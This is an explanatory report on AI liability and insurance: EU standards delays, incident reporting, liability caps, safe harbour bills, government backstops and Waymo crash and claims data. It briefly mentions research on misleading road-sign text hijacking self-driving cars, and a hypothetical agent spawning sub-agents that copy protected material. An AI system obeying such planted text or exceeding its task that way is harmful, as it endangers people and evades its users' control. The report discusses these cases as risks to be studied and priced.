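In the European Union, certification will matter partly because it brings a legal benefit. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised, authorities presume that it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the Council of the EU gives August 2026 as the new one.

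They missed that as well, for all but one standard. The exception is EN 18286, which was announced in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) and took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It covers the quality management system of companies that provide AI, so it is another management standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the rest as still in development. The Act will also require providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is, but no harmonised standard yet specifies how to measure that accuracy.

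The EU has therefore postponed the rules. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, move from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the first delay is mainly due to the late standards, since companies would otherwise have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks.

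Outsiders cannot easily predict what the remaining standards will contain. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the standards bodies work. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool today cannot be sure what the vendor will have to prove in 2028.

Research on medical devices suggests that unclear approval rules burden the first company most. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Ariel Dora Stern (2017) studied how long American regulators took to approve high-risk devices. The first company with a new type of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than those that followed. The novelty of the technology explained little of this difference. Approval became faster once the regulator published objective guidelines for that type of device.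 Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they could least afford the wait.

An AI developer that sought approval before the standards were finished would be in a similar position, and might prefer to let a rival go first. The EU's delay avoids that, but hospitals will wait longer for tools that meet the new rules.

While Stern studied uncertainty about the rules, Matthew Grennan and Robert Town (2020) studied uncertainty about the products in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*. They compared the use of coronary stents, the small tubes that hold heart arteries open, in the United States and the EU. The United States required more evidence before sale, so its hospitals had fewer stents to choose from and got them later. In Europe, the use of new stents shifted after launch in a way that suggested doctors were still learning which ones were good. American hospitals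 showed much less sign of this, presumably because the trials had already shown which stents were good.

Testing therefore reduced doctors' uncertainty but delayed access to new stents. Grennan and Town estimated that the American requirements came close to the best balance between the two, and that closer monitoring after approval could have improved on it. The finding supports serious testing of a hospital's AI tools, but these tools, unlike stents, can change after approval. The more often a tool changes, the less useful a trial before sale is, and the more important it is to monitor the tool afterwards.

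### Incident reports

One way to monitor AI in use is to collect reports of its failures. American aviation has collected reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report in confidence, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has no power to punish them. It removes their names and warns the industry about hazards.

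Trout and colleagues want NIST to run a similar voluntary database for AI. They also recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a database that insurers would share. In Europe, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

Incident reports can show how AI fails and what to fix, but cannot by themselves show how often it fails. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents for one diagnostic tool and ten for another. If hospitals used the first tool four million times and the second 100,000 times, the first failed once in 100,000 uses and the second once in 10,000, so the first had a tenth of the second's failure rate despite having four times as many incidents.

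Trends mislead in the same way. If use doubles in a year while the failure rate drops by a third, incidents still rise by a third. Reported incidents may rise further because more people have heard of the database. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, so they can't be used to calculate accident rates. Aviation accident rates come from compulsory accident investigations and records of hours flown.

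AI has no public measure of use equivalent to flight hours. Trout and colleagues compare an index of AI incidents with an index of AI usage, and list biases in both. The companies that run the models have better usage figures because they can count how often each customer uses them. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with those companies to track their policyholders' use. Suppose an insurer knew that the hospitals it covers had used a scan-reading tool two million times, and required them to report every serious failure as a condition of cover. It would then have the two numbers needed to calculate a failure rate. But it would not count a tumour that the tool missed and a different hospital found a year later, unless someone traced the patient back to the original scan.

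## Do liability caps remove uncertainty or move it to someone else?

Testing narrows the range of failure rates that a hospital considers credible. A liability cap doesn't change that range, but it limits what the hospital pays after a failure. Suppose the law caps the hospital's liability at $10 million in the running example, where a serious failure causes $20 million in harm. At an 8% yearly chance of failure, the highest the hospital considers credible, it now expects to gain $0.2 million a year instead of losing $0.6 million, so it adopts the tool even if it follows the worst-case rule.

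Injured patients bear the other $10 million. The table shows the expected yearly results in millions of dollars.

| | 0.5% chance of failure | 2% chance | 8% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital without a cap | +0.90 | +0.60 | −0.60 |
| Hospital with a $10m cap | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Patients with a $10m cap | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Hospital and patients together | +0.90 | +0.60 | −0.60 |

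The combined result for the hospital and its patients is the same with or without the cap. Without the cap, the hospital's result varies by $1.5 million between the best and worst credible cases. The cap moves half of that uncertainty, $0.75 million, to the patients, who did not choose the tool.

Adoption is worth $0.6 million a year to society if the chance of failure is 2%, which is the hospital's best estimate, but costs society $0.6 million a year if the chance is 8%, as the hospital fears. With its liability capped, the hospital gains from adoption in both cases. Whether the cap is useful or harmful therefore depends on which figure is right.

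A cap can also make insurance more useful. The $10 million policy, which was not enough to persuade the hospital when its liability was uncapped, now covers everything the hospital owes. After paying the $0.26 million premium, the hospital keeps $0.74 million a year whatever the failure rate. The insurer and the patients then bear all the remaining ambiguity.

### What caps do to precautions

The usual objection to caps is that they weaken the reason liability gives people to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out the standard result that, if everyone is well informed and the courts work properly, a firm that pays for all the harm it causes will keep adding precautions until the next one costs as much as the harm it prevents. A firm with too few assets to pay for the harm effectively has a cap already, and takes too little care.

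Suppose a second radiologist could check the tool's results for $0.15 million a year and halve the chance of failure. Under full liability, a hospital that acts on its best estimate of 2% would hire the radiologist, because doing so would cut its expected losses by $0.2 million a year. With the cap, the reduction would be only $0.1 million, so the hospital would not hire the radiologist, even though the radiologist would still prevent more expected harm than the job costs.

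A hospital that plans for 8% would hire the radiologist with or without the cap. Doing so halves the chance of failure, which makes the hospital's worst case under full liability a gain of $0.05 million, so it would adopt the tool without a cap. If a cheap precaution exists, a cap may be an expensive way to get the same adoption.

Ambiguity can also lead firms to take too much care. In *Does Ambiguity Matter for Ex Ante Regulation and Ex Post Liability?*, Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo used the smooth model to study managers of hazardous businesses, such as oil rigs, and found that those who dislike ambiguity spend more on precaution than is best for society. Earlier work by Kolstad and colleagues found the reverse, that uncertainty about liability makes firms spend less. In that work, uncertainty reduced the liability managers expected, and they did not mind the uncertainty itself.

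Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo's example also shows how a cap could correct excessive care. A manager chooses a level of precaution *x*, which costs *x*². Environmental damage is equally likely to be 1/*x* or 50/*x*. A manager who pays for all the damage and cares only about the average chooses *x* = 2.34 and spends about 5.5, which is best for society. A manager who does not know the odds and plans for the worse case would spend 8.5. If firms had to pay for only half the damage, that cautious manager would spend 5.4, almost exactly the right amount, but the manager who cares about the average would cut spending to 3.4.

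A court cannot easily tell which kind of manager it faces. Bolt and Espinola-Arredondo therefore suggest clearer laws as an alternative to lower penalties. Clearer laws would calm the cautious manager without giving the other one a reason to cut back.

*A Unilateral Accident Model under Ambiguity* (Teitelbaum, 2007) compares two legal rules for accidents that only the injurer can prevent. Under strict liability the injurer pays for any harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. Teitelbaum found that greater ambiguity makes pessimistic injurers more careful and optimistic ones less careful, and that neither rule is efficient in general. Negligence is less sensitive to ambiguity because an injurer that meets the court's standard owes nothing, so its beliefs about the accident rate matter less. That advantage depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is, which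 is hard to determine when AI changes every few months.

Chakravarty and Kelsey (2017), in *Ambiguity and Accident Law*, extended the analysis to accidents that both sides can help to prevent. A patient can do little to prevent a missed tumour, but the developer can test the model and the hospital can have doctors check its output. A rule that puts the whole loss on either the developer or the hospital weakens the other's reason to be careful.

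Someone still has to bear the ambiguity that remains after both have done what they can. *Liability Law under Scientific Uncertainty* (Franzoni, 2017) concluded that the injurer should pay for all harm if it minds ambiguity less than the victims do and can estimate the risk more precisely. A hospital with thousands of recorded cases can estimate a tool's failure rate better than a patient can, and the developer can usually do better still. On that view, a cap that leaves patients with half the loss shifts ambiguity to the wrong party.

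### The caps in vendors' contracts

AI developers already limit their liability by contract. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and that Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. The contracts typically include no guarantee of how well the model will perform.

If the hospital pays $200,000 a year for its tool, the vendor would owe it at most 1% of a $20 million loss. With an 8% annual chance of failure, that payment would lower the hospital's expected loss from $1.6 million a year to $1.584 million, which would not change any decision.

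These terms remove some ambiguity, but not in the hospital's favour. In an earlier example, an adopter's expected cost per case could be anything from $20 to $10,000, partly because it might bear anywhere from a fifth to all of each loss. If the contract makes clear that the adopter pays nearly everything, the range narrows to $100–$10,000. The worst case is unchanged, and the best case costs five times as much. An adopter that follows the worst-case rule will decide as it did before, and one that averages over the possibilities will be less willing to adopt.

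The adopter also keeps all the ambiguity about how often the tool fails and how much harm each failure does. The vendor knows more about both, so by Franzoni's reasoning it should bear a larger share. CSIS defends the terms by arguing that developers cannot price their own exposure either, so they cannot sensibly take on their customers' too. That may justify some cap, but it is a weaker defence of a cap set at twelve months of fees, because that amount depends on the software's price, not on the harm the software could do.

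Copyright is the main exception. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to compensate business customers for claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, but not for claims over deaths, injuries, discrimination, defamation or fraud. This division fits the theory fairly well, because only the developer knows what it trained the model on, while the harm from a wrong diagnosis also depends on how the hospital uses the tool.

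CSIS says that even large companies accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have so few developers to choose from. Small companies have less bargaining power and fewer assets to absorb a loss.

Contracts also leave some uncertainty. A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so an injured patient may still sue the developer directly. A court may also refuse to enforce a cap if the developer was grossly negligent. AI agents add to the uncertainty. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a market report, and the agent then creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The user gave a lawful instruction, and the developer can say it sold a general-purpose tool. The paper argues that it is hard to hold either of them responsible under existing law.

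### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from liability only if it meets stated conditions, such as passing an approved audit. In principle, this avoids the main problem with a simple cap. If auditors approve only tools with a yearly chance of failure below 4%, each hospital that adopts one benefits society by at least $0.2 million a year, even though patients bear some of the losses.

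But a hospital that trusts such an audit would adopt the tool under full liability too, because 4% is below its break-even point of 5%. The legal protection affects the hospital's decision only if other doubts remain. Suppose the hospital fears that a jury could award $40 million for a failure instead of $20 million. At a 4% chance of failure, it would then expect to lose $0.6 million a year in the worst case and would not adopt the tool. A safe harbour could change that decision, and would also give vendors a reason to pay for the audit.

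The strongest American proposal, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, would have the state's attorney general license independent organisations to verify AI systems. If a verified system injured someone or damaged property through a kind of risk the verification covered, courts would presume that the developer or adopter was not liable. The injured person could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of misconduct and proof that it contributed to the injury. Misconduct includes recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring corrections the verifier ordered.

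A patient harmed by an undiscovered flaw would therefore probably lose a lawsuit. Because these are the failures everyone knew least about, the bill would leave the most ambiguous losses with patients, who are the least able to judge them.

The bill also puts pressure on verifiers. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it approved caused a material harm of the kind it was meant to prevent, but could first allow time to fix the problem. If 100 hospitals used a tool with a 2% yearly chance of failure at each, there would be an 87% chance of at least one failure in the first year. Read literally, the rule could deter verifiers from approving worthwhile tools.

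Ohio's *House Bill 628* has not passed. The Ohio House of Representatives lists committee hearings on 3 and 11 March 2026, and CSIS reports that the bill was still in committee in early August. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects it to affect very few lawsuits at first.

The Connecticut General Assembly has passed a weaker law, *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which creates a trial scheme with up to five verifiers, running from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. A company sued for injury or property damage may show the court that a verifier approved its model for that kind of risk. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make required corrections, and it cannot use the evidence against state enforcement actions. CSIS writes that verification will have "defined evidentiary weight", but the Act only lets the court hear the evidence, without specifying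 how much it should count. The Act does at least require verifiers to reassess a model after a material change, since an audit can quickly go out of date.

California made a similar retreat. In 2025 the law firm Pillsbury advised companies to consider whether an early version of the state's bill, SB 813, would give certified developers a defence in court. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, does not create a safe harbour, although CSIS still describes the bill as doing so. It makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The state has until January 2028 to write the rules for approving verifiers, and no company has to use one.

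(Fathom, the CSIS paper's sponsor, has promoted all three measures. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) names it as that bill's sponsor.)

A hospital in Connecticut or California therefore gets little certainty from buying an audited tool. The audit may help in court, but nobody can say how much until judges and juries have decided some cases.

One proposal in Congress would increase developers' liability instead of limiting it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If it became law, a patient would have a clearer claim against the developer, and the hospital might owe less. Neither it nor the other main federal AI bills had passed as of early December 2026.

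### Liability in Europe

The European Union has moved away from caps. Its old product liability law let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024), which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, removes that option. It covers software, including AI, and bars manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability to injured people. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects that their own updates introduce.

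The directive still protects producers against some unknown risks. Unless a member state decides otherwise, a manufacturer is not liable for a defect that no one could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. This defence could matter a great deal for AI models whose behaviour even their developers cannot fully explain, and courts have yet to decide how broadly it applies.

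The directive also covers only some losses. People can claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but a hospital cannot claim for its own costs, and a loan applicant cannot claim for being wrongly rejected by a model. CSIS notes that the 1985 version produced few successful claims, and quotes law professor Andrea Bertolini's view that the revision keeps the limits that made the original ineffective.

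Victims not covered by the directive must usually prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make this easier, partly by having courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. It formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025. Rules on fault therefore still differ between member states, so an adopter that works in five countries may face different rules in each about who pays.

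### Nuclear power and terrorism

Caps and safe harbours leave victims with part of the loss. A government can instead promise to pay for losses too large for private insurers. CSIS proposes such a backstop for AI, based mainly on the Price-Anderson Act, which the United States passed in 1957 because insurers would not fully cover nuclear reactors.

Under the Act, each operator now buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, whichever plant had the accident. With about 95 reactors, this adds up to almost $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that. Congress has promised to take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate victims, but not to pay any particular sum. If damages exceeded these amounts, victims would depend on a future political decision for the rest.

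The second layer gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The Act also directs claims to the operator even if a supplier was at fault, so suppliers know they will not have to pay and victims know whom to pursue. Trout argues that insurance improves safety most under this kind of rule. The Act has had little testing, since the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million.

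Trout and colleagues have sketched an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The pool is the weak point because AI deployments depend so heavily on three developers that those three would have to provide most of the money. If they shared a $20 billion pool equally, each could owe nearly $7 billion, about 40 times the contribution for a reactor. The developer whose model had failed might also be facing other claims and losing customers.

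CSIS itself also points out that a reactor accident happens at one known place, under one regulator, while a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies in different industries. It may be unclear which losses belong to the same accident. If a lending model wrongly rejected 100,000 people over three years while its developer updated it 12 times, lawyers could argue that there had been one failure, 12, or 100,000.

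The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 has a different structure. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies that an attack was an act of terrorism and total insured losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer pays losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the government pays 80% of anything above that, within an overall limit of $100 billion a year. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums and $700 million in losses would pay $300 million, and the government would pay $400 million.

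The government can certify a cyberattack that used AI, but only as terrorism, so an accidental AI failure would not qualify. A new law for AI would need its own definition of a covered event, and a vague one would bring the ambiguity back. CSIS gives the example of the drug company Merck, which spent years in court over whether a war exclusion applied to $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack before settling in January 2024.

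A well-drafted backstop would lower the total cost of coverage as well as shift some losses to taxpayers. In the earlier example of 1,000 customers who shared one model and a 2% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, each policy cost about $98,000, mostly because of the capital the insurer had to hold. If the government paid all losses above $200 million, the price would fall to about $20,000. Taxpayers would take on an expected cost of $16,000 per policy, but the total would still fall by more than half because the government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding the money in advance.

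That saving is the best argument for a backstop, but a backstop shifts the ambiguous loss to taxpayers without making it any clearer how likely the disaster is. If the chance were 8% instead of 2%, taxpayers' expected cost would rise from $16 million a year to $64 million.

A government promise to cover the largest AI losses could change insurers' behaviour long before it paid anything, because insurers would have less reason to stop their customers from all relying on the same model. CSIS argues that such a backstop would cost nothing if AI turned out to be insurable, because it would never pay. But it acknowledges the danger of weakening insurers' incentives in the terrorism scheme, which Trout and colleagues regard as a subsidy in practice, and prefers the nuclear scheme because the industry pays first.

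### Medical implants

The best evidence that liability can hold back a technology comes from medical implants. Around 1990, some jaw implants and silicone breast implants failed in large numbers. Vitek, the main maker of the jaw implants, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from selling the material. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped or restricted sales of materials for permanent implants.

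*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials did not fall significantly, presumably because suppliers had many other customers. The drop in patenting therefore occurred among the companies that needed the materials.

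In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects suppliers of implant materials from liability if they deliver what the contract specifies and do not make or sell the implant. Patients can still sue the manufacturer, so liability stays with the company that designed the product rather than with suppliers that had little control over it.

The suppliers' withdrawal looks like non-participation, since they left the market instead of raising their prices a little. Ambiguity may have contributed, because nobody knew how many more implants would fail or what juries would decide. But a supplier that earns a few cents per implant might also leave because it knows that legal defence is expensive. The study shows the effect of liability risk as a whole and cannot separate the effect of ambiguity from that of known legal costs.

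If a small company builds a diagnostic tool on an AI developer's model, the developer could argue that it is in the same position as the suppliers. The comparison holds up if the small company changed the model heavily or used it against the developer's advice. Otherwise it is weaker, because DuPont sold a standard material that behaved predictably, whereas the developer largely determines what its model does and can change it after the sale.

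By contrast, another study by the same researchers, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017), found that after American states limited how much doctors and hospitals had to pay for malpractice, inventors there patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where doctors faced the most claims. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that prevent mistakes. A cap on the hospital's liability for AI could similarly reduce demand for safer diagnostic tools.

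### The case for full liability

The strongest reason to leave liability uncapped is that developers can often find out how risky their products are, and a cap may leave them no reason to try. Suppose a developer can sell its diagnostic tool to 100 hospitals for $200,000 a year each. As before, the tool has an 80% chance of being good (a 0.5% yearly chance of failure at each hospital) and a 20% chance of being bad (an 8% yearly chance). A perfect test would show which it is. The table gives the developer's expected yearly profit, ignoring its other costs.

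| Most the developer owes per $20m failure | Profit if the tool is good | Profit if the tool is bad | Most it would pay for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m (twelve months of fees) | $19.9m | $18.4m | Nothing |
| $5m | $17.5m | −$20m | $4m |
| $20m (full liability) | $10m | −$140m | $8m |

With liability capped at twelve months of fees, the developer profits even from a bad tool that fails at eight hospitals a year. A test would not change its decision to sell, so the test is worth nothing to it. Under full liability, the developer would expect to lose $20 million by selling the tool untested, so it would pay up to $8 million for the test and sell the tool only if it was good. Full liability therefore gives the best-informed company a reason to reduce the ambiguity rather than pass it on to others.

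A moderate cap can preserve some of this incentive. At $5 million per failure, the developer would still withdraw a bad tool and would pay up to $4 million for a test to identify one. If the test cost more, the developer would sell the tool untested, which full liability would prevent. Reputation may lead developers to test under any cap, particularly if hospitals talk to one another and can tell that the tool caused the failures.

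Customers can also learn about a tool's quality from whether its developer accepts liability. A developer that knows its tool is good would expect to pay $100,000 a year per hospital to cover every failure in full, while the developer of a bad tool would expect to pay $1.6 million. If the first offers full compensation for an extra $300,000 a year, the second would lose money by matching it, so the offer is evidence that the tool is good. A hospital should check that the developer has the money, since a start-up with $5 million in assets can promise $20 million and lose only the $5 million if it goes bankrupt.

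Even the largest AI developers could not pay for a disaster that cost several hundred billion dollars, so unlimited liability would still give them too little reason to prevent one. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance modelled on the nuclear power industry's. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, favours a narrow version in which the main developers would insure one another against catastrophes.

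Full liability can also discourage investigation if courts punish companies for what they knew. An engineer's memo warning of an 8% failure rate may save patients, but patients' lawyers could also use it as evidence against the developer. Under a negligence rule, a developer might therefore prefer not to test for the failure rate. A developer that must compensate patients for every failure, whether or not it was careless, has less to fear from such a memo because it would owe the money anyway.

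## Where has AI risk become measurable enough to price?

Insurers can now estimate the failure rate of driverless cars, which a liability cap would leave as uncertain as before. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars and logs every mile. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Police and mileage records for human drivers provide a baseline. Insurers also already had decades of claims for comparison, because most American states required drivers to carry liability insurance long before the first robotaxi.

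The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party claims against Waymo's cars with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers would have had (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Those percentages imply about 75 and 25 claims for human drivers. Compared only with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, Waymo still had 86% and 90% fewer claims (Waymo, 2024).

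Liability claims are useful for pricing because they depend on who was at fault. If another driver hits a Waymo stopped at a red light, the collision appears in the crash reports but does not normally lead to a claim against Waymo. By Jang's figures, crash reports are more than ten times as common per mile as liability claims.

Waymo's two injury claims are too few for an insurer to set an exact price. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.29 claims per million miles (95% confidence interval). But even the top of that range is less than a third of the human rate, so an insurer can be confident that Waymo's cars cause fewer injury claims than human drivers do.

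Later studies cover more miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, examined 736 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a crash rate for Waymo 68% below that of human drivers. Waymo publishes its own figures through June 2026.

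| What the researchers counted | Driverless miles | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage claims (Swiss Re) | 25.3m | 0.36 | about 3.0 | 88% |
| Injury claims (Swiss Re) | 25.3m | 0.08 | about 1.0 | 92% |
| Crashes people would report to police (IIHS) | about 50m | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| Crashes with any injury (Waymo) | 271.3m | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
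| Crashes with serious injury or death (Waymo) | 271.3m | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

(The IIHS rates come from Smart Cities Dive. The human claim rates follow from the percentages.)

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains only a little of the difference, because crashes in which an airbag inflated were also 82% rarer, and Waymo notes that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

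### What the record leaves open

Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths statistically. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet with the same rate would average 2.7 fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and a fleet with half that rate would average 1.4. Chance could easily hide a difference that small.

Rare losses like these could make up most of the price. If property claims averaged $5,000 and injury claims $50,000, they would cost an insurer about 0.6 cents a mile at the claim rates in the Swiss Re study. A $50 million jury award once every 500 million miles would add ten cents a mile. Waymo has driven about half that distance, so even a record with no such award would not rule out awards at that rate.

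Self-driving cars may also fail in ways that human drivers never have. Insurance Journal's *Emerging Risks to Watch* (2026) describes research suggesting that misleading text on a road sign could let an attacker take control of a self-driving car. Insurers can't use claims from human drivers to estimate how often that will happen.

Software updates also make the risk harder to price. Waymo pools crashes from all its software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each version. Jang treats every release as a change in the insured risk, but could distinguish only three versions in the public crash reports, and one version accounts for about 99% of the records.

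New cities are easier to handle, because insurers have long combined a little local experience with more experience from elsewhere. In the standard method, called credibility theory, the estimated rate for a city is

$$\hat r=Zr+(1-Z)m,\quad\text{where}\quad Z=\frac{w}{w+K}$$

Here *r* is the city's own crash rate, *m* is the average crash rate across cities and *w* is the number of miles driven in the city. *K* is larger when each city's rate varies more from quarter to quarter, and smaller when the cities' underlying rates differ more from one another.

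Jang applied this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, compared with an overall average of 5.59. But Waymo had driven only about seven million miles there, so Austin's own record gets a weight of 0.12, and its estimated crash rate is 6.1 per million miles. Phoenix's record, based on 47 million miles, gets a weight of 0.46.

A city with no miles has a weight of zero, so an insurer has to rely entirely on data from the others. Jang's fuller model also accounts for how similar the cities' streets are. For Miami, it gives a 95% range of 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, about a 250-fold difference. For Denver, whose streets are more like those of Phoenix and Austin, the range is 0.2 to 3.9. These limits depend heavily on Jang's starting assumptions, and the model's central forecasts, roughly one crash per million miles, are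 well below the rate in any of the four cities. The forecasts should therefore not be used to set prices, but the widths of the ranges give some idea of how much precision an insurer loses without local data.

An insurer that planned for the worst case in Miami would assume only about twice the four-city average, because most of the range lies below that average.

Another concern is that Waymo helped produce the evidence. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and according to IIHS only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. An error in that mileage is unlikely to explain the results, because Waymo's injury rate would match that of human drivers only if it had driven less than a fifth of the miles it reports.

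A bigger problem is the lack of mileage data from Waymo's competitors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that studies of crash rates can cover only the operators that publish their mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate. Operators with good records have the most reason to publish, so an insurer should not assume that other companies' cars are as safe as Waymo's.

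### The freeway suspension

All the safety comparisons above come from ordinary streets. Freeways account for 22% of the crashes that human drivers report to the police, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but Waymo has driven too few miles on them to publish a comparison.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

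Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, although the order applies only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas that had the service, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

The DMV acted on a known defect, but the risk was still ambiguous because nobody knew how often the cars would enter a closed lane or how much harm that could cause. The failure of the earlier fixes also made it harder to judge whether the next one would work. Crash statistics were little help because they omit cases where a car drives into a construction zone without hitting anyone. The danger to road workers could grow for months while the measured crash rate stayed low.

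When one human driver ignores a road closure, that is weak evidence about how other drivers will behave. But Waymo's cars share a driving system, so a fault in California is a reason to worry about cars in Arizona, and an insurer that covers the whole fleet faces correlated losses. The order still allowed Waymo to operate on ordinary streets, where the evidence was much better.

### Half price for automated miles

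At least one insurer already charges a separate price for automated miles. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that in January the American insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile rate by about 50% for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving system switched on. Lemonade identifies those miles through Tesla's data connection. The offer began in Arizona, with Oregon due to follow in February.

Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) describes Tesla's product as driver assistance, so Lemonade is pricing the software together with the person who supervises it, which is a different risk from Waymo's.

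The evidence is also weaker. Lemonade cites Tesla's own figure of seven times fewer major collisions. If that held for all claims, expected costs would fall by 86%, so a 50% discount suggests that Lemonade does not fully rely on the figure. Lemonade has reason to be careful, because drivers choose when to use the system and may use it mostly on easy roads.

Tesla's own insurance business is even more cautious. According to Electrek, it offers at most 10% off, on only some parts of the premium, to customers who use the system for at least half their driving. A driver who automates half of all miles saves 25% of Lemonade's mileage charge, so the gap between the two insurers is smaller than the fivefold difference Electrek describes, but it is still considerable for what is nominally the same system. Lemonade can probably recover from setting a price too low, since ordinary car claims are frequent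 enough for it to find out within a year or two.

### Paying when the error rate is too high

Munich Re's aiSure policies pay when a model's measured error rate exceeds an agreed level. According to Prosiegel's *Insuring AI* (2023), the company's underwriters look at how the vendor trains, monitors and updates the model. They also review stress tests and check how performance has varied over time and between groups of cases.

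They look mainly for two kinds of change. The inputs may change, as when a customer's new scanner produces blurrier documents, or the right answer for the same input may change. The podcast Data Science Conversations gives the example of house valuation systems that lost more than $300 million because they did not adjust when prices fell.

A made-up contract shows why these changes matter so much to the price. Suppose a tool that got 1.5% of invoices wrong in tests will read 100,000 a year. The vendor promises an error rate of no more than 2%, and the insurer pays $100 for each error above 2,000. If the true rate stays at 1.5%, yearly errors will nearly always total between 1,420 and 1,580, so bad luck alone will almost never trigger a payment. The price therefore depends mainly on the chance that the rate changes.

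| What happens during the year | Insurer's probability | Error rate | Errors above 2,000 | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 80% | 1.5% | 0 | $0 |
| Documents get harder to read | 15% | 2.5% | 500 | $50,000 |
| A new invoice format confuses the tool | 5% | 4% | 2,000 | $200,000 |

The expected payment is $17,500, and adding 30% for costs gives a premium of about $22,750. If the vendor promised an error rate of 1.5% instead of 2%, the premium would rise to about $37,300, mostly because the insurer would have to pay for another 500 errors whenever the tool got worse.

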